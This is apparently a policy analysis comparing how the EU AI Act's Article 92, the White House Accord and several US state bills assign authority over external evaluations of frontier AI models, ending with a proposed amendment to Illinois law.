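Article 92 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself instead of relying on evaluators that developers choose. It can do this if the information it has received is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce such requests, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

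In the terms of Adan and colleagues, this power gives the Commission, a public body, both framework authority and a legal claim on the developer's infrastructure. Neither METR nor Britain's AI Security Institute has both when it tests an unreleased model. A company that disliked the Commission's first evaluation could not simply decline the second. However, the power is meant for particular cases, so it won't lead to routine testing of every release. The Commission would also have to find experts in the same small pool as everyone else.

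### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and gives evaluators no legal right of access. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord, although it negotiated the scope of those assessments. If such assessments are enough to meet the commitments, a company can meet them and still have much control over what outsiders examine.

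Voluntary commitments can also have legal consequences. The Illinois General Assembly prohibited companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore break Illinois law by exaggerating what its outside assessors found, even if it invited them voluntarily.

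### Who sets the method under each instrument

| Instrument | Who mainly sets the method | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Who picks the evaluator | Independence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's framework | Yes, every year from 2028 | Developer | No financial interest between the two; no pay for results |
| California SB 813 | The evaluator, subject to state designation | No | Developer | No operational dependence; no pay for results |
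| California AB 1405 | Nobody | No, but auditors must register | Client | No job talks during an audit; no ties that impair judgment |
| Connecticut's pilot | The state | No | Company, from up to five approved IVOs | State approval |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | The state, once CAISI has written standards | Yes, twice a year | From licensed IVOs | Federal licence |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer's framework, and the evaluator after release | For signatories, with exceptions | Developer, by published criteria | Independent and qualified |
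| AI Act, Article 92 | The state | When the Commission decides | Commission | Commission staff or independent experts |
| White House Accord, as OpenAI applies it | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | No | Developer | Depends on each agreement |

Only one American state has enacted a compulsory outside evaluation, and it uses the developer's own standard. Another state uses a public standard but has made evaluation voluntary. The two federal bills might change this, but Congress has passed neither.

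### Leaving the method open

Lawmakers have good reason not to write test methods into statutes, because the methods quickly go out of date. If a law had fixed the budget for each hacking task at one million tokens a few years ago, it would now force evaluators to understate the danger, since models in the AI Security Institute's tests were still improving at 50 million. The Illinois Act's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations may also become outdated, since a developer that learns to train equally dangerous models with less computing power would fall outside the Act.

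Laws can be written to allow for this. California's agency must review its criteria regularly. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Ohio bill, HB 628, under which an IVO could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. Virginia has been even more cautious and has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

Most people who know how to test AI models work for developers or have close ties to them, so if lawmakers rushed to prescribe a method now, developers might well draft it. That method would then have the force of law and be harder to replace than a company's framework.

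When a law leaves the method open, the choice tends to fall to whoever has the most bargaining power. In Illinois the developer chooses the method through its framework. In California the IVO formally chooses, but it needs customers, and they can switch to another IVO or forgo evaluation altogether. Leaving the method open also makes results hard to compare. A regulator who receives ten clean audits based on ten different frameworks can't tell from the verdicts which company had the easiest test.

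Lawmakers have been fairly definite about which harms matter, and most have chosen catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues see this as a "developer-defined evaluation agenda". They mention a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Illinois uses almost the same figures. The similarity doesn't prove that Illinois copied a developer, and there are sound reasons to begin with the worst outcomes. But under such a definition, an auditor could approve how a company handles the risk of biological weapons without checking whether its model gives dangerous medical advice.

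A law can take the choice of method away from the developer without prescribing a method. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for research on online platforms. Researchers choose their own question and have to show that the data they want is "necessary for, and proportionate to, the purposes of their research". The platform can ask for changes and offer other data, but it doesn't design the study.

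Illinois could get some of the same benefit from a small amendment. Its auditors already have to report on compliance, internal controls and their own methods. The amendment could also require them to report whether the company's tests and thresholds would be likely to detect the catastrophic risks that the Act defines. Company B's auditor would then have to give a view on the 15-point threshold, and could use whatever method was best at the time. The first natural occasion for the change is the state emergency management agency's report on recommended updates to the Act, due by 1 January 2029.
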